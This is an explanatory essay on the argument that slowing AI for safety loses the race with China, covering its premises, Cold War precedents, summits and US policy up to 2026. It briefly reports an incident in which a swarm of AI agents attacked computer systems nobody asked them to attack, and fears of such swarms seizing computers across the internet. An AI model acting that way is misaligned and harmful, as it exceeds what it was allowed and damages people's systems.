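# AI as a strategic priority in global technology competition, and the argument that hesitation loses the race

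## What does the claim say that hesitation loses the AI race?

The American and Chinese governments, like many others, treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a technology that will help to determine which countries are richest and strongest. Many who hold that view also conclude that slowing AI down for the sake of safety is itself dangerous, because a rival will not wait. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow the rate at which their models become more capable, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). President Donald Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as The Business Times reported in *‘Whoever wins AI wins’* (2026).

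Trump's remark is a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. That reasoning, referred to here as the hesitation argument, is that slowing AI development out of caution gives a rival a lasting advantage, so caution is the greater risk. The argument depends on several separate claims about technology, rivals and danger, and people who repeat the slogan do not always believe all of them.

### Why AI counts as a strategic high point

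Chinese policy writers call AI a strategic high point (战略制高点), a position from which a country expects to gain advantage in many other fields, as an army on a hill commands the ground around it. Xi Jinping used the image in 2018, when he said that China must occupy "the high ground of AI core technology", according to *Develop and control* (2018) in the *South China Morning Post*. A writer on Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology news site, calls AI the strategic high point of competition between great powers and adds that whoever moves early will have more say internationally. The opportunity is also seen as one that may pass. Chinese leaders believe that their country can join a technological revolution at its start for the first time in centuries, according to the Center for Strategic Translation, which translates and explains Chinese policy texts.

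The claim is about AI, rather than batteries or satellites, mostly because AI has so many uses. The leading systems are general-purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such systems with "narrow" AI, which does one job, such as playing chess. An improvement to a general-purpose system can help an insurer, a hospital and a spy agency at about the same time.

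AI also has direct military uses. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the Chinese army is buying commercial models, including some from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. It also cites Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find weaknesses in software without human help and chain them together. The same skill is useful for defence. With access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

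Anthropic also expects advanced models to speed up research, shortening development cycles in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI would bring leads in other fields. Some forecasts go much further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. It also cites sceptics, who answer that even brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production.

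### How companies build the leading models, and how others follow

When people talk about an AI race, they usually mean a race over frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A company trains a model by running a program that adjusts the model's weights, an enormous set of internal numbers, until its outputs improve. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute", and so does running the finished model for customers. Most compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, and American companies design the best ones. This is why export controls matter. They are legal limits on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to certain countries, mainly China.

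A country's lead is the time, usually measured in months, that another country takes to match its best models. A follower can shorten that time without matching the leader's compute. One way is distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies distill their own models to get cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to Chinese companies distilling American models on a large scale without permission. Followers also learn from published methods and pay less for data than the pioneers did. All these gains are called drafting, after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding in the leader's slipstream.

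Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Businesses like these models because they can adapt them and don't have to depend on the developer's servers. The developer gives up control, because users can remove any safeguards it built in.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, which developers cannot yet do reliably. One of Amodei's two reasons for writing his September essay was an incident involving OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

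His other reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones that then help more. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Rendall and colleagues describe a loop that also includes hardware, since better AI can help engineers design and make chips and attracts the money that pays for more of them. If the loop became fast enough, the result would be what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and a lead of a few months might then be worth far more than in ordinary industries.

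### The argument in five premises

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the hesitation argument but take care to reconstruct it first. Their version concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Politicians seldom confine themselves to AGI, so a wider statement fits the public debate better:

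1. AI will largely decide which countries rank highest economically and militarily.
2. Being first brings an advantage that lasts.
3. Rivals will not slow down if we do.
4. Caution slows us appreciably.
5. The harm of falling behind exceeds the harm that caution would prevent.

So we should not slow down.

The argument needs all five, and each can be tested separately, with different evidence. The history of earlier technologies is evidence about whether early leads last. Release dates and test scores show how far apart the countries are, and the Chinese government's conduct is evidence about whether rivals would slow down. Someone who believes that AI will decide the military balance can still reject the conclusion if they think that early leads don't last or that safety testing adds only a few weeks.

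"We" is whichever country the speaker has in mind, most often the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the argument as one about national self-interest. A speaker who says America should win for everybody's sake must also assume that an American victory would be much better for the world than a Chinese one.

The claim about rank rests on a causal argument. Sufficiently capable AI could do most kinds of work, including research. Output and technology would then advance much faster, and a country with a large enough economic and technological lead could turn it into military superiority. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, excerpted by the Washington think tank CNAS in *Noteworthy* (2025), says that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. Even *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues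 at length against building AGI at all, grants that the argument from science and growth is compelling, but it disputes the assumption that a state could control what it had built.

The claim that being first brings a lasting advantage has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the leader gains a first-mover advantage, which comes from being early and persists after others have caught up in skill. In the strong form, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Anthropic's paper makes a milder case, recommending policies that might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months and arguing that more compute brings better methods, which bring a more durable lead. How frightening it is to lose depends heavily on which form is true, because the losers may catch up in time if the winner cannot dominate, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out.

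As for rivals, Amodei himself, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), gave a blunt version in January, eight months before calling for a slower pace. If every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would simply carry on, and given the value of the technology and the absence of any means of enforcement he did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop. Others reach the same result from incentives alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, with payoffs like these (ours first, the rival's second):

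| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| We race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. If the rival holds back, racing gets us 4 instead of 3; if the rival races, racing gets us 2 instead of 0. So racing is better whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice and also races, and both get 2 when they would have got 3 if both had held back. On these payoffs, we can predict that the Chinese government will not slow down, whatever its character. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later dispute the payoffs.

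"Caution" covers measures that burden developers to very different degrees. Amodei's first proposal is to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. A legal cap on the speed of progress would be a much heavier burden. Safety commitments fall between the two. They are public promises by companies or states to test, limit, delay or stop development under stated conditions. Supporters of the hesitation argument often count ordinary regulation as well. OpenAI, for example, has argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would damage America's chances against China. Whether a delay is appreciable depends on the size of the lead. A country that is eight months ahead and takes two months for precautions is still six months ahead, provided that its rival does not speed up as a result. Amodei wants what he calls pacing, which means deliberately slowing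 gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he accepts that the American lead over China limits how far pacing can go.

The last premise weighs the harm of losing the race against the accidents and misuse that caution might prevent, and people disagree about how bad each would be. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk that the technology poses. Anthropic's reason for fear is that dictators have always needed human enforcers, and powerful AI may free them from that need. As for accidents and misuse, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the OpenAI incident, but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

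Supporters of racing question how much of that harm a slower pace would avert. They say alignment researchers need more capable models, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing the models also slows the safety research. Amodei thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

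### Three losses under one name

People who warn against hesitation tend to combine several losses. In a single sentence of his September essay, Amodei says that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers.

Benefits forgone are the cures, inventions and income that arrive late or never. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Patients would bear this loss even if only one country existed, and it would grow if all countries slowed down together.

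A country's relative position is its rank against other countries. It can fall even as the country gets richer and healthier, and it would not change if the country and all its rivals slowed by the same amount. Evidence that delay causes deaths is therefore not enough to show that delay lowers a country's rank.

Influence over rules means having a say in the technical standards and norms that govern how everybody uses AI. Anthropic argues that the political systems in which developers build the most advanced models will shape those norms, including whose security the technology protects. Kumari, writing from New Delhi, argues that most other countries may have little influence over the rules if the United States and China hold the best models, the chips and the compute. The problem for these countries is less their own hesitation than how far behind they are.

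### Three races under one name

The word "race" causes similar trouble. Anthropic dislikes it because it suggests that somebody can win for good, and prefers to call it a continuing contest. In practice, governments compete in at least three ways at once. The Trump administration names all three in *America's AI Action Plan*: the country must have the most powerful AI systems, lead the world in applying them, and drive the adoption of American systems, hardware and standards abroad.

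The contest to build the best model gets most of the attention. Anthropic considers it the most important, arguing that capable models also win customers. Success depends on compute, talent, data and better methods, and this is the contest where people measure leads in months.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use across an economy or an army. A country with the second-best models could come out ahead in diffusion if its factories, hospitals and ministries adopted them faster, and Anthropic concedes that China might make up for weaker models in this way. The Action Plan says diffusion matters economically because growth and new jobs come from the uses of a technology.

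Selling AI abroad is a contest over whose models, chips and data centres the rest of the world relies on, and price and openness matter a lot. According to figures Kumari cites from *Fortune* magazine, Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, a larger share than American ones, although American companies were months ahead in performance. Anthropic adds a fourth front, resilience, meaning a country's ability to stay politically stable while AI changes its economy.

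Slowing down means something different in each contest. Amodei's pacing would slow capability gains from new frontier models, but a hospital could go on installing existing models at full speed. A strict approval process for medical AI would slow that adoption and leave frontier development largely unaffected. With export controls, the American government deliberately gives up sales abroad to stay ahead in building the best model.

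## How did AI become a strategic priority for governments?

The argument that hesitation loses the race is older than modern AI. Twice in the twentieth century, American politicians and officials warned that a rival was about to pull ahead in a decisive technology, and both times the rival turned out to be weaker than they had said.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this supposed "missile gap" when he ran for president in 1960.

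The missile gap came from comparing the number of missiles the United States planned to build with the number American analysts expected the Soviets to build. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, explains that analysts had little evidence for the Soviet number beyond a few flight tests and a rough guess at factory capacity. In 1960 the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of 1961. The Army and Navy expected about 50, which was still too many. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the high guesses by boasting in 1959 of mass production.

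Spy satellites settled the question of whether the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, yielded more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In September 1961 American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). By then the gap favoured the United States, and Bird and Bird think it probably had since 1959.

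The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and put the number at about 50. He based this partly on the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy, which he thought pointed to a large missile force. The slogan had also drawn attention away from a threat that did exist. The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe.

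By the time the photographs arrived, alarm over Sputnik had already led the American government to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once and put new money into science and student aid. Politicians had also learned that voters would respond to a technological lead if it was expressed as a number.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

The next alarm, about AI itself, came in October 1981, when the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, and reason. The government planned to spend about $450 million and expected industry to contribute at least as much. A research institute for the project opened in Tokyo the following April.

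The most influential warning came from Edward Feigenbaum, a prominent American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984), in *The fifth generation*, argued that national wealth would come to depend more on knowledge than on land, labour or capital. They warned that machines that embodied knowledge would turn their owner's small advantage into a decisive one, and that the United States had no national plan for the technology it had pioneered. Their case already included two premises of the hesitation argument, that AI decides a country's economic rank and that an early lead grows. But they criticised Americans for indifference, not for too much caution about safety.

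Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted a large budget increase, and his director, Robert Cooper, had to win support for it. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme that followed, traces how the justification changed between drafts. In September 1982 Kahn justified the spending by competition with Japan, and in May 1983 he replaced Japan with the Soviet Union. The summary of DARPA's public plan, also titled *Strategic Computing* (1983), justified the programme by the needs of the armed forces. It promised autonomous vehicles, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million.

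Congress cared most about Japan. Cooper and Kahn had visited and come back believing that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path, but Cooper used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted to Roland and Shiman. Other computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum as "chicken little", but members of Congress listened to him, and a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee urged Cooper to spend substantially more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year. *Project START*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes Britain's Alvey programme, the European ESPRIT programme and MCC, a research consortium of American companies, as responses to the Japanese challenge.

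Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research but did not achieve the machine intelligence it had promised. The programme had some technical successes, and its managers kept the parts that worked. Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, had doubted that AI was ready, but the panel reported in December 1984, when the programme was well under way.

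Japan did no better. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 *New York Times* report that the government had spent $400 million, missed many of its goals and begun offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The computer industry had changed direction during the project's ten years, so Japan's willingness to stick to a long-term plan, usually considered a strength, worked against it. The main benefit was that the project trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

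### From a board game to a national commission

AI became a high-level political concern again after AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in March 2016. Go, which comes from China, has far too many possible positions for a computer to check them all. AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then by playing against itself, whereas the Fifth Generation engineers had used logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules for a machine to reason with. AlphaGo's win suggested to governments that a country with enough data, compute and talent could make quick progress on problems that hand-written rules had failed to solve.

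In May 2017, AlphaGo beat the Chinese Go player Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in Wuzhen, China. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". Two months after the match, the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever becomes the leader in AI will rule the world. This is probably the most quoted sentence in the debate, but people usually leave out what he said next. He added that he would not like to see anyone hold a monopoly, and that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge with other countries as it shared nuclear technology. Russia has never been close to leading in large AI models, so the remark was a poor guide to Russian strength. But it gave Western officials a short statement, from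 a hostile head of state, of the most extreme form of the claim that AI determines a country's rank in the world.

In February 2019 Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made keeping the US lead in AI an official aim for the sake of the economy, national security and American influence over how the technology develops. Trump told federal agencies to prioritize AI research, open more government data to researchers and reduce barriers to using AI, but the order included no new funding.

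In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that China could overtake it within a decade. The commission wanted the government to raise non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and to make the armed forces "AI-ready" by 2025. It also wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making chips, partly by restricting China's access to the machines that make them.

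As precautions, the commissioners asked for more testing of military AI and for an agreement with Russia and China that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But they opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because they did not expect Russia or China to honour one. This claim about what rivals would do, the third premise of the hesitation argument, thus became a reason for a specific American policy.

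### Chips, a Manhattan Project and a second Sputnik

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The department cited military and human rights concerns, saying that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its own citizens.

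Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason three weeks earlier. He said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Unlike a lead of a couple of generations, the largest possible lead is a goal that a country can never be sure it has met, so it can always find a reason to go faster. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and the researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that the Biden administration was reportedly also trying to secure a lead over China in reaching AGI. The controls came almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and so before the public excitement about AI.

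In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Critics noted that the commission had chosen as its model the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb rather than Apollo, the public programme to reach the Moon. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

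Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article in a newsletter about the politics of AI, checked that claim against the commission's own report. It found only a handful of mentions of AGI in 793 pages, all in passages recommending that America build it, and no evidence that China was racing to do the same. The commissioners also defined AGI inconsistently, both as AI that is as good as humans and as AI that surpasses the sharpest humans at everything, and referred to a product, "ChatGPT-3", that never existed.

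The missing evidence matters more than the technical errors, since a commission can get product names wrong and still be right about China. Obsolete concedes that the missing evidence does not rule out a Chinese race. But the commission proposed a wartime effort based on a rival's intentions and did not document those intentions in 793 pages. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing after America's AI Action Plan was published in July 2025, still saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. According to them, most of the Chinese leadership's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent.

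Two months after the commission's recommendation, people who feared China had much stronger evidence to point to. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On mathematics and programming tests, it did about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had first appeared four months earlier. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run for the model R1 was built on, a figure that left out earlier experiments and the cost of buying chips. On 27 January the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call.

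The Sputnik comparison captured the shock of seeing a supposedly backward rival do something difficult in public, but it fits less well in other respects. The Soviets had done something first, while DeepSeek had matched an American model months later. Outsiders could also learn very little from Sputnik about how many missiles the Soviets had, whereas engineers anywhere could run R1 and test it themselves. R1 was good evidence that the American lead was short, but little evidence that the Chinese government wanted AGI. People who already believed in the race took it as proof of both.

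### From "safety" to "impact"

Over the same years, governments also held a series of summits on AI. The first, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focused on the technology's dangers. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They agreed to work together to understand those risks.

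| Summit | Emphasis of the main declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety of frontier models | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Access, inclusion and sustainability | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access, growth and social benefit | Signed | Signed |

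In Seoul, safety was still prominent but became one of three equal goals. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to say in advance which risks they would consider intolerable. The French government called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and the first priority in the Paris statement was to make AI more accessible in order to reduce digital divides. The statement mentioned safety only in a list of adjectives that included "open", "inclusive" and "ethical", and it dropped the earlier warning of catastrophe. The American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation in his speech there. America and Britain both declined to sign, with Britain complaining that the text did too little on global governance and national security. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

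India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Secure and trustworthy AI is one of its seven themes, and the others include economic growth, science, skills and wider access to computing resources. The declaration's initiatives are voluntary.

Fear of losing a race was only part of the reason for the change. As more countries joined, the agenda moved towards what most of them lacked. A government with no frontier developer needs affordable compute and trained people more than rules about frontier models. Still, by 2026 the only regular meeting of heads of government on AI was mostly about how to get more AI.

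### How much the earlier alarms prove

Critics of the AI race often cite the missile gap. Obsolete does so, noting that OpenAI's chief lobbyist warned of a "compute gap" in November 2024. The parallel is good on one point, since in 1960 the highest estimates came from the military service that would gain from them, and in 1983 Cooper promoted a threat he did not believe in. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that American AI companies now invoke Chinese AGI in the same way to resist regulation. This is a reason to ask for the evidence behind such warnings, though people with something to gain are sometimes right.

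The missile gap and Japan's Fifth Generation project are poor guides to what China can do in AI. Belief in the missile gap lasted because outsiders could not check the Soviet arsenal, whereas researchers can download Chinese open-weight models and test them within days. The Fifth Generation project failed because its technology did not work, but today's models already write most of the code at major AI companies. Anyone who says that China's AI will fail as Japan's did has to explain what would stop it.

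A rival's intentions are still hard to see. Bird and Bird observe that the real task for American intelligence was to prove that the Soviets had not deployed large numbers of ICBMs, which only photographs of every possible site could do. Satellite photographs cannot show that the Chinese leadership has decided not to pursue AGI, so a government that demands proof will probably never relax.

Two false alarms are also a small sample, and critics chose them because they were false. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

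The missile gap was real by about 1970, when the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, which had built up its own force in the 1960s. The people who had raised the alarm could say that they had been early, but their critics could say that the American build-up had helped to produce the Soviet one. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Obsolete reprinted, raises the same possibility about AGI, that an American crash programme might start the race with China that it was supposed to win.

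## Why does the United States government treat slowness as the greater danger?

American officials give several reasons for not slowing AI down. They say China would take the lead, regulation kills young industries, and big companies ask for safety rules to keep out small ones. Only the first reason depends on there being a race. The combination of reasons varies by document, and the military makes the most uncompromising version of the argument.

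### Regulation as the threat

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed the White House order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or cancel whatever conflicted with the new policy, but did not require them to assess whether the safety measures worked. If a change could not be made immediately, agencies had to grant every exemption they could until it was.

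The order does not mention China or any other rival. Trump attributes American leadership to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs, so the danger he describes is bad American policy.

Vance (2025) argued in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* that American companies had experimented and invested in AI on a scale nobody else matched because the government had left the industry alone. He expected the world to spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, more than half of it in the United States. Strict rules now, in his view, would take away the freedom that produced this lead. He cited the European Union's data protection law as a warning, saying it forces small firms to either pay endless compliance costs or block European users.

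"The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vance said. He argued that it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. But safety testing takes very few resources away from building power plants, and the allies he criticised in the same speech for driving reliable power off their grids had not done so out of worry about AI. He also credited light regulation for the American lead, which is hard to check because the United States also had the best chip designers and the most investment capital.

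Vance's greatest fear was that a new industrial revolution would never arrive. He was worried about losing its benefits rather than falling behind other countries. Late in the speech, he described authoritarian regimes as stealing American technology and selling cheap, subsidised equipment. He used them to persuade other countries to buy American, and hardly at all to explain why America had to hurry.

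He also warned that the people who demand the strictest rules very often already dominate the market. When a huge company asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company. Economists call the second outcome regulatory capture. Strict rules can lead to it because a huge company can afford a compliance department that a start-up can't. The warning doesn't depend on competition with China, and it bears more on how to write a rule than on whether to have one, since a government can limit a rule to companies that spend enormous sums on training.

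In July 2025, the administration again presented AI as a contest with a rival when it published *America's AI Action Plan*. The introduction compares AI to the space race and says America must win this race too. Much of the rest is about removing obstacles. The plan tells officials to ask businesses which federal rules hinder them, to review consumer protection investigations that began under Biden, and to consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related money.

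The plan also identifies slow adoption as a problem, particularly in large organisations such as hospitals, and calls for a "try-first" culture. The causes it lists include distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for managing risk, neither of which deregulation would fix. It acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It therefore proposes a research programme, led by DARPA, to make models easier to understand and control, treating some safety research as a way to speed up adoption.

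### The fight over state laws

With Biden's order gone, most of the rules that worried AI companies came from the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision on 1 July.

Amodei had criticised the moratorium, and the White House held such positions against his company, Anthropic. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that the administration thought Anthropic was slowing its efforts to stay ahead of China. David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic said it agreed with Trump that winning was important.

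Trump tried again in December 2025 with the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order's argument, which is close to the hesitation argument, is that the United States is racing its adversaries for supremacy, that its companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation, and that fifty different sets of state rules are cumbersome, especially for start-ups. Trump also objected to the content of some state laws, saying that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

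A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump used lawsuits and money:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" laws. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
- Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.

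Only Congress can permanently settle whether states may regulate AI development. In March 2026 the White House (2026) asked it to bar them from doing so, and from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. States would keep their general laws on fraud and the protection of consumers and children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal regulator.

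The administration objects both that state AI laws differ and that they slow developers down. Following fifty rulebooks is a real problem for a small company, but a single strict national law would solve it as well as a lenient one. To show that the national rule must be "minimally burdensome", the administration would need evidence that state laws slow the leading developers enough to matter in the competition with China. The December order contains no estimate of any such delay. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating a regulator, AI developers would escape many state rules and face few federal ones.

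### A voluntary month

By the spring of 2026, the hacking skills of models such as Claude Mythos Preview had given the administration its own reason to examine models before release. Trump was due to sign an order on the subject on 21 May. The White House had already invited executives to the ceremony, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

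Trump privately signed a version of the executive order on 2 June. BGR calls it scaled back from the earlier version, while Lennett calls the two nearly identical. One dispute was over how long the government could examine a model. Industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

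Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose those partners, so that hospitals, banks and utilities get time to fix their systems. The Treasury runs a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

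Developers' participation is entirely voluntary, and Trump ruled out using the order to create a compulsory licence. He also repeated that America leads because it refuses to stifle innovation. Still, the order shows that the administration does not regard every delay as a defeat. A developer that took part would release its model perhaps a month late and could keep training the next one in the meantime. This suggests the White House objects much more to compulsion than to a few weeks' wait.

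### "Speed wins": the military version

The military has taken this view furthest. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy as a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and told his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

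Hegseth did not define "alignment". In a document about AI, the word most naturally has its technical sense, but officials also use it to mean agreement between offices, which would make the sentence an ordinary complaint about bureaucracy. The instructions that follow fit both readings, because he wanted both less internal negotiation and faster fielding of systems that might misbehave.

The strategy rests on seven "pace-setting projects":

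| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulations for developers and commanders |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence becomes new weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Deterrence relies less on fixed postures and more on changing pressure |
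| GenAI.mil | Three million soldiers and civilian staff get leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | A standard method for building agents that do office work |

Each project has a single leader, who reports progress every month to the deputy secretary and the department's head of research. Hegseth wanted a first demonstration by the intended users within six months. Each service, command and agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow soon after.

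Other deadlines apply to the whole department. The armed forces should have the newest AI models within 30 days of public release, and this is to be a main criterion for choosing suppliers. An official who refuses a request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth's list of barriers includes testing, evaluation and certification. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to permit "any lawful use", a demand that was central to the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic.

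Hegseth measures success mostly by pace: how quickly a project deploys its systems, how long each cycle of improvement takes and how many people use the result. He also asked for a measure of "mission impact" and said that future funding should depend mainly on use and impact. The department reported that GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, had about 1.1 million users by February 2026, more than a third of the intended total. That is fast for any large organisation, but the number of users is little evidence of whether their work improved.

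The military case for hurrying is serious. Hegseth wants small teams to give operators AI, get their feedback within days and release improvements faster than an enemy can adapt. If systems become reliable mainly through use, a force that waits for a reliable system will never get the experience needed to build one. Hegseth also says that America has two decades of combat data that no other military can replicate, and that the data are worthless if developers can't access them.

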